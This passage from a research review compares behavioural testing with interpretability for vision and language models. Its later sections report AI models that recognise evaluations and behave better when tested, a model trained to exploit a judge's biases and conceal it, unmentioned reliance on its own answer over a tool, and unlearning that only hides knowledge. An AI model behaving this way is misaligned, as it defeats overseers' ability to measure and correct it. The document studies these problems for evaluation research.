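To test whether attention contributed to the improvement, the researchers added a constant to the attention scores of visual tokens in the later layers of the untrained model. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points in FrozenLake and by 1.1 to 2.9 points in the other environments. Favouring text tokens lowered FrozenLake accuracy by 5.6 points. Attention therefore seems to explain part of the improvement.

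The claim that perception did not improve is less well supported. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the encoder probe reached only 21–24%, but a probe in the middle of the untrained language model reached 47.86%. All the language model's visual information comes from the encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained information that the encoder probe missed. A flat score from such a probe therefore can't show that the encoder learned nothing.

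### Failing to see or failing to know

Some questions require knowledge as well as sight, such as where the insect in a photograph is native to. In July 2026, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, sorted the errors of four models on such questions by asking follow-up questions:

1. They asked whether the image showed the correct person, place or species, and then asked the same about three wrong ones. The model had to answer all four questions correctly, which random guessing would achieve one time in 16.
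2. If the model recognised the subject but had answered the original question wrongly, they asked again with the subject's name in the question.
3. If the model now answered correctly, they concluded that it knew the fact but could not recall it from the picture. If it was still wrong, they counted the fact as unknown.

| Outcome, range across models | Plants and animals | People, landmarks, logos and paintings |
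|---|---|---|
| Subject not recognised | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Fact known but not recalled | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Fact unknown | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

Missing knowledge was usually the largest category, so Veikherman and colleagues' finding that most errors involve unused visual information doesn't extend to every kind of question. Facts that a model knows but can't recall are also unused information, and Vo and colleagues identified them without looking inside the model. They warn that the categories are practical labels and may not be the true causes of the errors. For example, a model might recognise a moth well enough to pass the first test but not precisely enough to recall its range.

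Vo and colleagues then trained probes to predict the categories before the model answered. They scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve, whose chance level depends on how common each category is. Probes predicting whether the answer would be correct scored 62.7, compared with 29.6 for random guessing. Probes separating unknown facts from unrecalled ones scored only 53.5, compared with 49.8 for random guessing.

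The highest score, 97.0 compared with 31.4 for guessing, came from separating unreadable images from images of unfamiliar subjects. But the researchers made every unreadable image by adding blur, noise or compression to a picture the model had recognised. The probe may therefore have learned to detect the damage rather than whether the model could see the subject.

### Right answers without the image

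MMMU-Pro is a multiple-choice test that pairs expert-level questions with images. Lee and colleagues tested GLM-5.2, the text-only model they had connected to an image encoder, on 1,730 of these questions. The model scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, while random guessing would score 12.2%.

The images therefore added 14.5 points, or about 250 correct answers. That is roughly a quarter of the full score, but guessing contributes to the score both with and without images. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for this by subtracting the chance level from both:

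retention = (score without images − chance) / (score with images − chance)

For GLM-5.2, this is (42.3 − 12.2) / (56.8 − 12.2) = 30.1 / 44.6, or 0.67. The model keeps about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing without the images. The same calculation gives very different results for other tests.

| GLM-5.2's score on | With images | Without images | Guessing | Advantage kept without images |
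|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, an earlier version of MMMU-Pro | 71.4% | 63.6% | 26.4% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro | 56.8% | 42.3% | 12.2% | 67% |
| BLINK, questions with one image | 50.9% | 41.7% | 41.9% | about 0% |

BLINK tests visual skills such as judging depth. Without the images, GLM-5.2 does no better than chance on BLINK, but it seems to keep 82% of its score if the scores aren't corrected for chance.

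The totals also hide categories where images lowered accuracy. Images raised GLM-5.2's accuracy on MMMU's accounting questions from 36.7% to 56.7% but lowered it on the art questions from 63.3% to 56.7%. On BLINK questions about how much light two surfaces reflect, the images lowered accuracy by 14.1 points.

GLM-5.2's score without images comes from what its language model learned from text. Models trained on images can also answer many such questions without the images. *MMGist* (2026) tested five models from different companies on text alone, and they averaged 51.2% accuracy on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams.

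If a model scores well on a test without the images, its correct answers when it has them are weak evidence that it used them. It may still use the images, even for questions it could answer from the wording alone.

Models can improve at answering visual questions by training without images. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B by reinforcement learning on geometry problems, replacing every diagram with a grey rectangle. When they tested it with real diagrams, its accuracy rose by 12.5 points, about half the 23.8 points gained by training with the diagrams. A seven-billion-parameter model gained nearly four-fifths as much. The improvement almost disappeared when the researchers also removed the diagrams at test time, so what the models had learned helped mainly when a diagram was present.

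### Blurring the image

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred the images in twelve benchmarks at seven increasing levels, the strongest of which made object outlines indistinguishable. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it matched the original answer at every level, so answers that changed and later changed back did not count.

| Model | Answers unchanged at every level | Change in overall accuracy at the strongest blur |
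|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.2% | −22.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.7% | −28.4 points |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 48.1% | −12.4 points |

Zhou and colleagues also stress that the unchanged answers stayed accurate. On RePOPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in the picture, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but the unchanged answers, about half the total, were 93.3% correct. This is not very surprising, because an unchanged answer is the same one the model gave to the sharp image. A random half of the original answers would also have been about 93% correct.

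A model's answer can also stay the same even if the model used the image at first. Suppose a model is asked whether a sharp photograph shows a dog, and it uses the image to answer "no" correctly. If it also defaults to "no" whenever an image is too blurred to read, its answer never changes. RePOPE accuracy near 50% would be consistent with such a default. Zhou and colleagues estimate that random guesses on a yes/no question would match the original answer at all seven levels less than 1% of the time, but this assumes that the guesses are independent. A fixed default would match far more often.

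The blur results are therefore better evidence about the benchmarks than about the models. They show that many questions can be answered correctly without fine detail. Results from deleting visual tokens are similarly hard to interpret. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that removing a random 75% of the tokens lowered accuracy by only about 3% on POPE, another test of whether objects are present. But a large object covers many patches, and the encoder spreads information between patches, so the remaining quarter of the tokens may be enough to recognise it.

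### Can a probe learn the answer itself?

High probe accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined this with probes that read a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The label stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed by recognising words and memorising their labels, without any grammatical information. They define

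selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The more complex probe was hardly more accurate on parts of speech, and it could have learned almost any labelling of the words. This is an argument for simple probes, although they may miss information stored in a more complicated form.

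Control tasks also have a weakness, because they assume that the activations contain nothing that helps with a random task and that any success must therefore come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after its probe reached 74.48% on random labels, even though other tests had suggested that the probe was highly selective. Activations usually reveal which word they came from, which is much of what the control task requires.

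Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention; a control task or a simple probe is not enough. The studies of unused information use these methods inconsistently.

| Study | Probe | Check on the probe | Intervention in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veikherman and colleagues | Logistic regression on one score per layer | Noise added to the object | More attention to the object |
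| Sheta and colleagues | Two-layer network | Shuffled labels | None |
| Vo and colleagues | Linear classifier or small transformer | Comparison with random guessing | None |
| *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* | Two-layer network | Comparison across training | More attention to the image |
| Zhou and colleagues | Small neural network | Accuracy on new images | Activations copied between runs |

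Sheta and colleagues base their check on control tasks, but they shuffle the labels, which makes it a weaker test. Hewitt and Liang's random labels follow a rule that a probe can memorise and apply to new sentences. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so even a powerful probe should do no better than chance on new images. Doing better than chance with the real labels shows that the activations contain something relevant to the question, such as the objects' colours and positions. The probe might still have combined this information into an answer that the model never computed.

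Zhou and colleagues went furthest in testing whether a model uses the information it represents. They used pictures that contradict expectation, such as an ostrich with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but in only 6 of the edited versions. In about half of the cases where the model wrongly gave the expected count, a probe on at least one intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50%.

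The researchers then patched the last position's activation from the edited picture into the run on the ordinary one. This moved the model's preference towards the edited count by 0.067 at layer 26, 0.223 at layer 27 and 0.301 at the last layer. Patching at the last layer must reproduce the full difference between the runs, so 0.301 is the effect of the edit on the model's output. Patching at layer 27 had about three-quarters of that effect, and patching at earlier layers had little. A probe could therefore read the count in layers where it had almost no effect on the answer. However, the visual tokens still came from the ordinary picture, so later layers may have replaced the edited count with the usual one.

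### Which mismatches could better questions reveal?

Answers that don't need the image inflate a model's score, and testers can detect them without access to activations. Running the test without images takes little effort and shows how much of the score comes from text. Paired images provide a stricter test. Ye and colleagues made 600 pairs of coordinate plots. Both plots in a pair came with the same question, but one change between them altered the correct answer. A model earned credit only if it answered correctly for both plots, so a model that ignored the image and gave the same answer twice would score zero.

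The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with real diagrams for 400 steps, in two runs. Accuracy on the geometry test rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, but accuracy on the pairs fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. The model had therefore become worse at finding and reading a named point, a decline that the geometry score did not show.

Suitable training can have the opposite effect. Ye and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on scenes in which it had to find a point from a description, such as "the lowest point", and then read its coordinate. The model's accuracy on new, more crowded scenes rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. Thirty steps of training with grey rectangles produced almost no gain.

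Unused information instead makes a score understate what the activations contain. Better questions can reveal some of this information. When Vo and colleagues named the subject, for example, the model recalled the fact. But better questions are less useful for finding where the failure occurred. If a model misjudges the colour of a red traffic light, a tester can crop the photograph and ask again. A correct answer would show that the model can recognise red, but not whether the original visual tokens contained the colour, because the encoder has now received a different image.

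The choice of repair may depend on that distinction. Han and colleagues, for example, relied on probes to decide that a video model needed a different encoder. In EzPoints, the card values were already readable from the encoder, so replacing it would probably not fix the model's mistakes. This reasoning is weaker for the errors that Veikherman and colleagues attribute to unused information, because extra attention to the right object corrected only a quarter of them.

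## Can behavioural testing replace inspection?

Researchers using only behavioural tests have shown that models can answer questions about images they were not given, and that training can make a model worse at reading plots. If better tests keep exposing faults like these, inspecting a model's internals may be a harder way to learn the same things.

### The case for testing outputs

A model affects people only through its outputs, so if it reads every chest X-ray correctly, a patient has little reason to care how it represents a rib. Inspection tools can also give conflicting results, as the lenses did for where "dog" appears in GLM-5.2.

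Behavioural tests are also open to more people than inspection is. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, distinguish four levels of access to a model. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations. "De facto white-box" access lets an evaluator run any procedure on the model without copying its parameters, and white-box access has no restrictions. Outside evaluators mostly get black-box access, so they can't use a probe or a lens on many commercial models. Tlaie and Farrell argue that these evaluators should get more access, partly because a model's behaviour can change with the setting where people use it.

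Even with black-box access, careful tests can reveal something about how a system reaches its results. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. They would get the same score, but someone who watched them or changed the situation could tell them apart. The paper also cites a robot controller that used only full power or none. It matched ordinary controllers on standard benchmarks but could have damaged real hardware. In another comparison, learned walking policies did about as well as simple rhythmic controllers that used no sensors, but the learned policies became much worse when researchers added sensor noise.

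This is a stronger case for testing than one based on scores alone. But Cherep and colleagues describe their programme as complementary to interpretability. One lesson they draw from the history of psychology is that studying only inputs and outputs limits how well we can understand behaviour.

### Two models that pass the same test

Two models can give the same answers throughout a test but behave differently elsewhere. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) develops this into a formal argument about alignment, meaning whether a model follows its developers' intended norms in every situation.

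Let θ be a complete description of how a model behaves. It determines the probability of each action a,

π_θ(a | h, z)

where h is the interaction so far and z is any other signal the model can use. A test covers a finite set of interactions, and P_θ is the distribution of results it would produce for a model described by θ. The test verifies θ only if every other description θ′ would produce a different distribution. If P_θ′ = P_θ for some θ′, no analysis of the results can distinguish the two.

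Santos-Grueiro concludes that good behaviour on a test can't identify a model's alignment uniquely. The argument makes these assumptions:

- The test is finite, and the evaluator has only the model's outputs.
- The model's behaviour can depend on a signal that carries some information about whether a test is taking place.
- The possible models include one that behaves well on the test and differently elsewhere.

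In an invented example, two video models report whether there is a pedestrian on the road. Every test clip has a small logo in the corner, but clips from customers' cars don't.

| | Test clip with a pedestrian | Customer's clip with a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | "pedestrian" | "pedestrian" |
| Model B | "pedestrian" | "road clear" |

Suppose a tester initially gives a 90% probability to having model A and 10% to having model B. Both models would pass the test with certainty, so after a perfect score the probability of model B is

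(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1

which is where it started. A million more clips with the logo wouldn't change it.

A tester who covered the logo would expose model B immediately. The argument shows that for any finite test, some faulty model could pass it. It doesn't show that one faulty model could pass every test people might devise, or that such models are common.

The signal also has to be quite reliable for a faulty model to escape notice. Santos-Grueiro counts a model as "evaluation-aware" if its behaviour depends on any signal correlated with testing, however weakly. Model B would still meet this definition if 1% of the test clips lacked the logo, but it would fail the test because it would miss about ten pedestrians in 1,000 clips that each contained one.

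Two models that behave the same on a finite test could still differ on other inputs, even if neither can recognise tests. Testers normally reduce this risk by drawing test inputs at random from ordinary use. Evaluation awareness makes this less effective, because a model that recognises a test may respond differently than it would to the same kind of input in ordinary use.

Santos-Grueiro showed that such a model is possible by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, with ordinary supervised training. The model complied when a prompt openly indicated an evaluation but behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. A model can also come to depend on such cues by accident, when it overfits to regularities in the test. This may be the more immediate concern for vision models, since a shared camera, file format or clip length could serve as the cue.

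Inspection could help distinguish models A and B. Replacing the activations that represent the logo would change model B's answer but not model A's. Finding the logo in the activations would not be enough, because model A might also represent it without using it. A researcher would also have to suspect that the logo matters, or have a tool that detects unexpected influences.

"Unlearning" methods try to make models forget hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined the neurons of published language models trained to forget material about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Both hiding and removing knowledge would lower a model's score on questions about the material, but hidden knowledge might come back.

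### What 1,000 clips can show

Random testing gives a useful bound on how often a model fails. If it fails on a proportion p of clips, its chance of getting through 1,000 independent clips without a failure is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect result, set

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If a model handles 1,000 test clips without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a service that processed a million clips a day would still have 3,000 failures daily. The bound for n clips without a failure is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clips.

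The bound applies only to clips like those in the test. Suppose the tester filmed all 1,000 in daylight, but 20% of the clips in ordinary use are filmed at night. The model could fail on every night-time clip and still produce the same test result, so its overall failure rate could be slightly above 20%. If 50 of the test clips had been filmed at night, the bound for night-time clips would be 5.8%.

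Clips from the same recording also provide less information than independent ones. If a tester cut 1,000 clips from 50 recordings, and the model got either every clip from a recording right or every clip wrong, the effective sample size would be 50. The bound would again be 5.8% instead of 0.3%.

Coverage is harder for video because clips can differ in more ways than still images. Suppose a tester chooses five settings each for lighting, background and how much of an object is hidden. That makes 125 combinations, so 1,000 still images could include each one eight times. Adding five settings each for camera movement, object speed and event length raises the number to 15,625, and 1,000 clips can cover at most 6.4% of them. The order of events adds more possibilities, since six events can happen in 720 orders. Most combinations probably don't need separate tests, but the tester has to know which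 ones matter.

Frame sampling also complicates tests on video, because moving the start of a clip by a second can change which frames the model receives and whether they include a brief event. Another problem is that a model can answer many questions about video from a single frame. If 900 of a test's 1,000 clips have such questions, only the other 100 test the model's understanding of time, and a perfect result on those gives an upper bound of about 3% on its failure rate.

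Two robot models that start from the same scene may soon face different scenes because they move differently. A fixed set of test images therefore can't cover what will happen in use.

### When an interpretation counts as evaluation

A middle position is that some interpretations are themselves a form of testing. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for this. A claim about a model's internals must be falsifiable, so that some experiment could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, with the same mechanism appearing in repeated runs and on unfamiliar inputs. It must also be predictive, so that researchers can use it to anticipate failures they haven't observed.

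One example is a translation model that turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish phrase "el doctor", with a neuron that controls whether it writes "el". In an artificial training set where all doctors are men and all men are doctors, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Its role in choosing "el" implies that the model is choosing gender by profession, which may be an unwanted bias, only if it represents "doctor".

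A researcher can't tell which of the two labels is right from the neuron's activations on the training set, however carefully they examine them. Testing the neuron on a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job could distinguish the labels. So inspection has its own identifiability problem, and the solution is similar to the one for outputs, which is to find inputs for which the competing explanations predict different results.

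Lee, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many current methods fall short. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours, or has different effects on similar inputs. Sometimes several features seem to control the same behaviour, and researchers have no principled way to choose between them. One sparse autoencoder trained on conversations learned a feature for refusing requests, but the feature didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

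Some image models first predict concepts that experts have defined, then base their answer on those concepts. In a study of knee X-rays, correcting the predicted concepts significantly improved the model's assessment of osteoarthritis. But the model needed training on the experts' labels, so the study doesn't show that researchers can find equally useful concepts in a model trained without such labels.

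A plausible label from one lens isn't yet an evaluation by these standards. The failed-grasp feature in the robot model π0.5 comes closer, because researchers used it to predict which training data affected recovery from a bad grasp. A prediction from activations is most useful when testers couldn't have made it as easily from the model's outputs.

### Google DeepMind's change of approach

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, write that progress towards that goal had been disappointing and that most existing techniques struggled with large models and long chains of reasoning. More capable models had also begun to show safety-relevant behaviour that researchers could study directly.

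The team now measures its work on "proxy tasks", which stand in for a longer-term goal and give objective results on current models. One such task is to find a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. The team starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting, and develops more complicated ones only if those fail.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders illustrates the reasoning. It spent much of 2024 on them and found designs with lower reconstruction error, but couldn't tell how much a given improvement mattered. It learned more from testing a practical prediction, that probes on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data. For the most part they didn't. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders but didn't dismiss them, because they were still good at finding things no one had thought to look for.

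Its main example of successful work comes from Anthropic. Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When they subtracted a steering vector for test recognition, derived from a single pair of prompts, the rate rose to about 8%.

This example supports both sides. The original tests gave a misleading result, which the researchers exposed by changing the model's activations, but they needed a behavioural test to measure the 8%. The steering might also have caused some of the misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues say that a core difficulty is distinguishing the effects of test recognition from the side effects of an intervention.

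Critics worry that the new approach gives up too much. One reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their work would be useful. Another reply counters that most progress comes from smaller steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if researchers keep only the methods that beat black-box baselines, they will select for performance on proxy tasks rather than for understanding. Proxy tasks can test understanding, as the search for a hidden goal does, but they favour questions that researchers can already score.

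### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a method that describes an activation in whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two networks that begin as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

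L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. For example, if activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients can't pass through the verbalizer's choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. This reward doesn't require readable text, so the researchers first train both networks on summaries written by another model, and add a penalty that helps keep the descriptions readable. The FVE is about 0.3–0.4 after the first stage and 0.6–0.8 at the end.

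The networks could in principle learn a private code that only looks like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the text's meaning.

Anthropic used the method in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. This fault was visible in the outputs, but the method's descriptions suggested where to look for its cause. In one case, they referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the model began to reply in Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples with prompts translated into English and responses left in the original language.

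In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this account.

Using this method, the researchers also found signs that the model recognised tests without mentioning it. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the description of any token referred to an evaluation. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

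The rate depends heavily on the rule that one description out of 50 is enough to flag a response. If each description had a 0.1% chance of mentioning an evaluation by mistake, about 4.9% of responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would be flagged by mistake. However, the rate rose when researchers steered the model towards test recognition and fell when they steered it away. In 11 evaluations with more realistic prompts, it stayed the same or fell. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the rate to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model recognises a test. In one evaluation, in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed test recognition less often than the model's own writing did.

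Individual statements in the descriptions are often false. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the text didn't mention. Statements are more reliable when they describe the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recur at several neighbouring tokens. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that no one can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement.

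The researchers also tested whether the descriptions help an automated auditor. They used a small Claude model that had been trained for an earlier study to exploit known biases in an automated judge and to conceal this. For example, the judge supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. Auditors that could read the descriptions sometimes identified the underlying cause of the model's odd behaviours without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But the descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that the auditors found. Questioning the model was enough to reveal many of them, and the descriptions mainly helped to connect them to a common cause.

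The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under audit, so it had already learned about the biases and may have drawn partly on that knowledge instead of reading everything from the activation. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from a later layer named specific biases but not their common cause.

### Anthropic's new priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change similar to Google DeepMind's. The team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but over the previous year it had given more weight to research that it expected to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

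Developers have relied on a model's outputs and written reasoning to detect problems, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective.

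Anthropic also needs to investigate past incidents, such as models attacking real computer systems during security tests. Outputs and logs record what a model did, but investigators want to know what in its context led to the decision. Another aim is to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations.

### What applies to images and video

In this debate, nearly all the evidence for looking inside models comes from text. This includes the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the work on unlearning, the fine-tuned Llama model and the experiments with natural language autoencoders. Santos-Grueiro's formal argument applies to any kind of input, but none of these studies includes a video model built to behave well only during tests.

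For images and video, the best evidence shows that inspection can help people improve a model. In the arrow-of-time study, for example, researchers used probes to choose a new encoder and connector. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives two more examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what affects an image classifier and used it to find a more accurate one. Later, researchers improved vision transformers by adding register tokens, which are extra positions that don't represent any image patch. In such cases, inspection guides the repair, but researchers still test the model's outputs to confirm the improvement.

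Researchers could train a natural language autoencoder on visual tokens. One trained only on text might work poorly on them, because visual and text activations can differ considerably, especially in early layers. The fraction of variance explained would be informative even if the descriptions weren't always accurate. If it were much lower for visual tokens than for text, despite similar training, this would suggest the activations contain visual information that short descriptions don't capture. Comparing still images with video could show whether motion is especially hard to put into words.

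### Which method answers which question

| Question | Testing outputs | Inspecting activations |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model fail on a given kind of input? | Gives a rate with a margin of error | Gives no rate by itself |
| Does the answer depend on the image? | Remove or change the image | Block or replace the visual tokens |
| Where did the model lose the information? | Gives indirect clues | Compare probes and interventions at each stage |
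| Does the model behave differently when it recognises a test? | Make tests resemble ordinary use | Look for test recognition and steer against it |
| Did a repair work? | Compare answers before and after | Check whether the intended part changed |

Both methods are better at finding a fault than at proving there is none. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but says that "failure to do so tells us little." A successful behavioural test at least gives a numerical bound for similar inputs. Inspection gives no comparable bound, because researchers don't know how much of the model their tools have missed. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability.

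Behavioural testing and inspection are most useful together when inspection suggests which inputs to test. Suppose a probe indicates that a video model loses track of objects that pass behind one another, and such clips make up 1% of ordinary use. If a tester collects 300 of these clips and the model passes them all, its failure rate on them is probably below 1%. A random sample would need about 30,000 clips to include as many. The tester should also keep a random sample, because the most serious failures may involve something the probe wasn't trained to detect.
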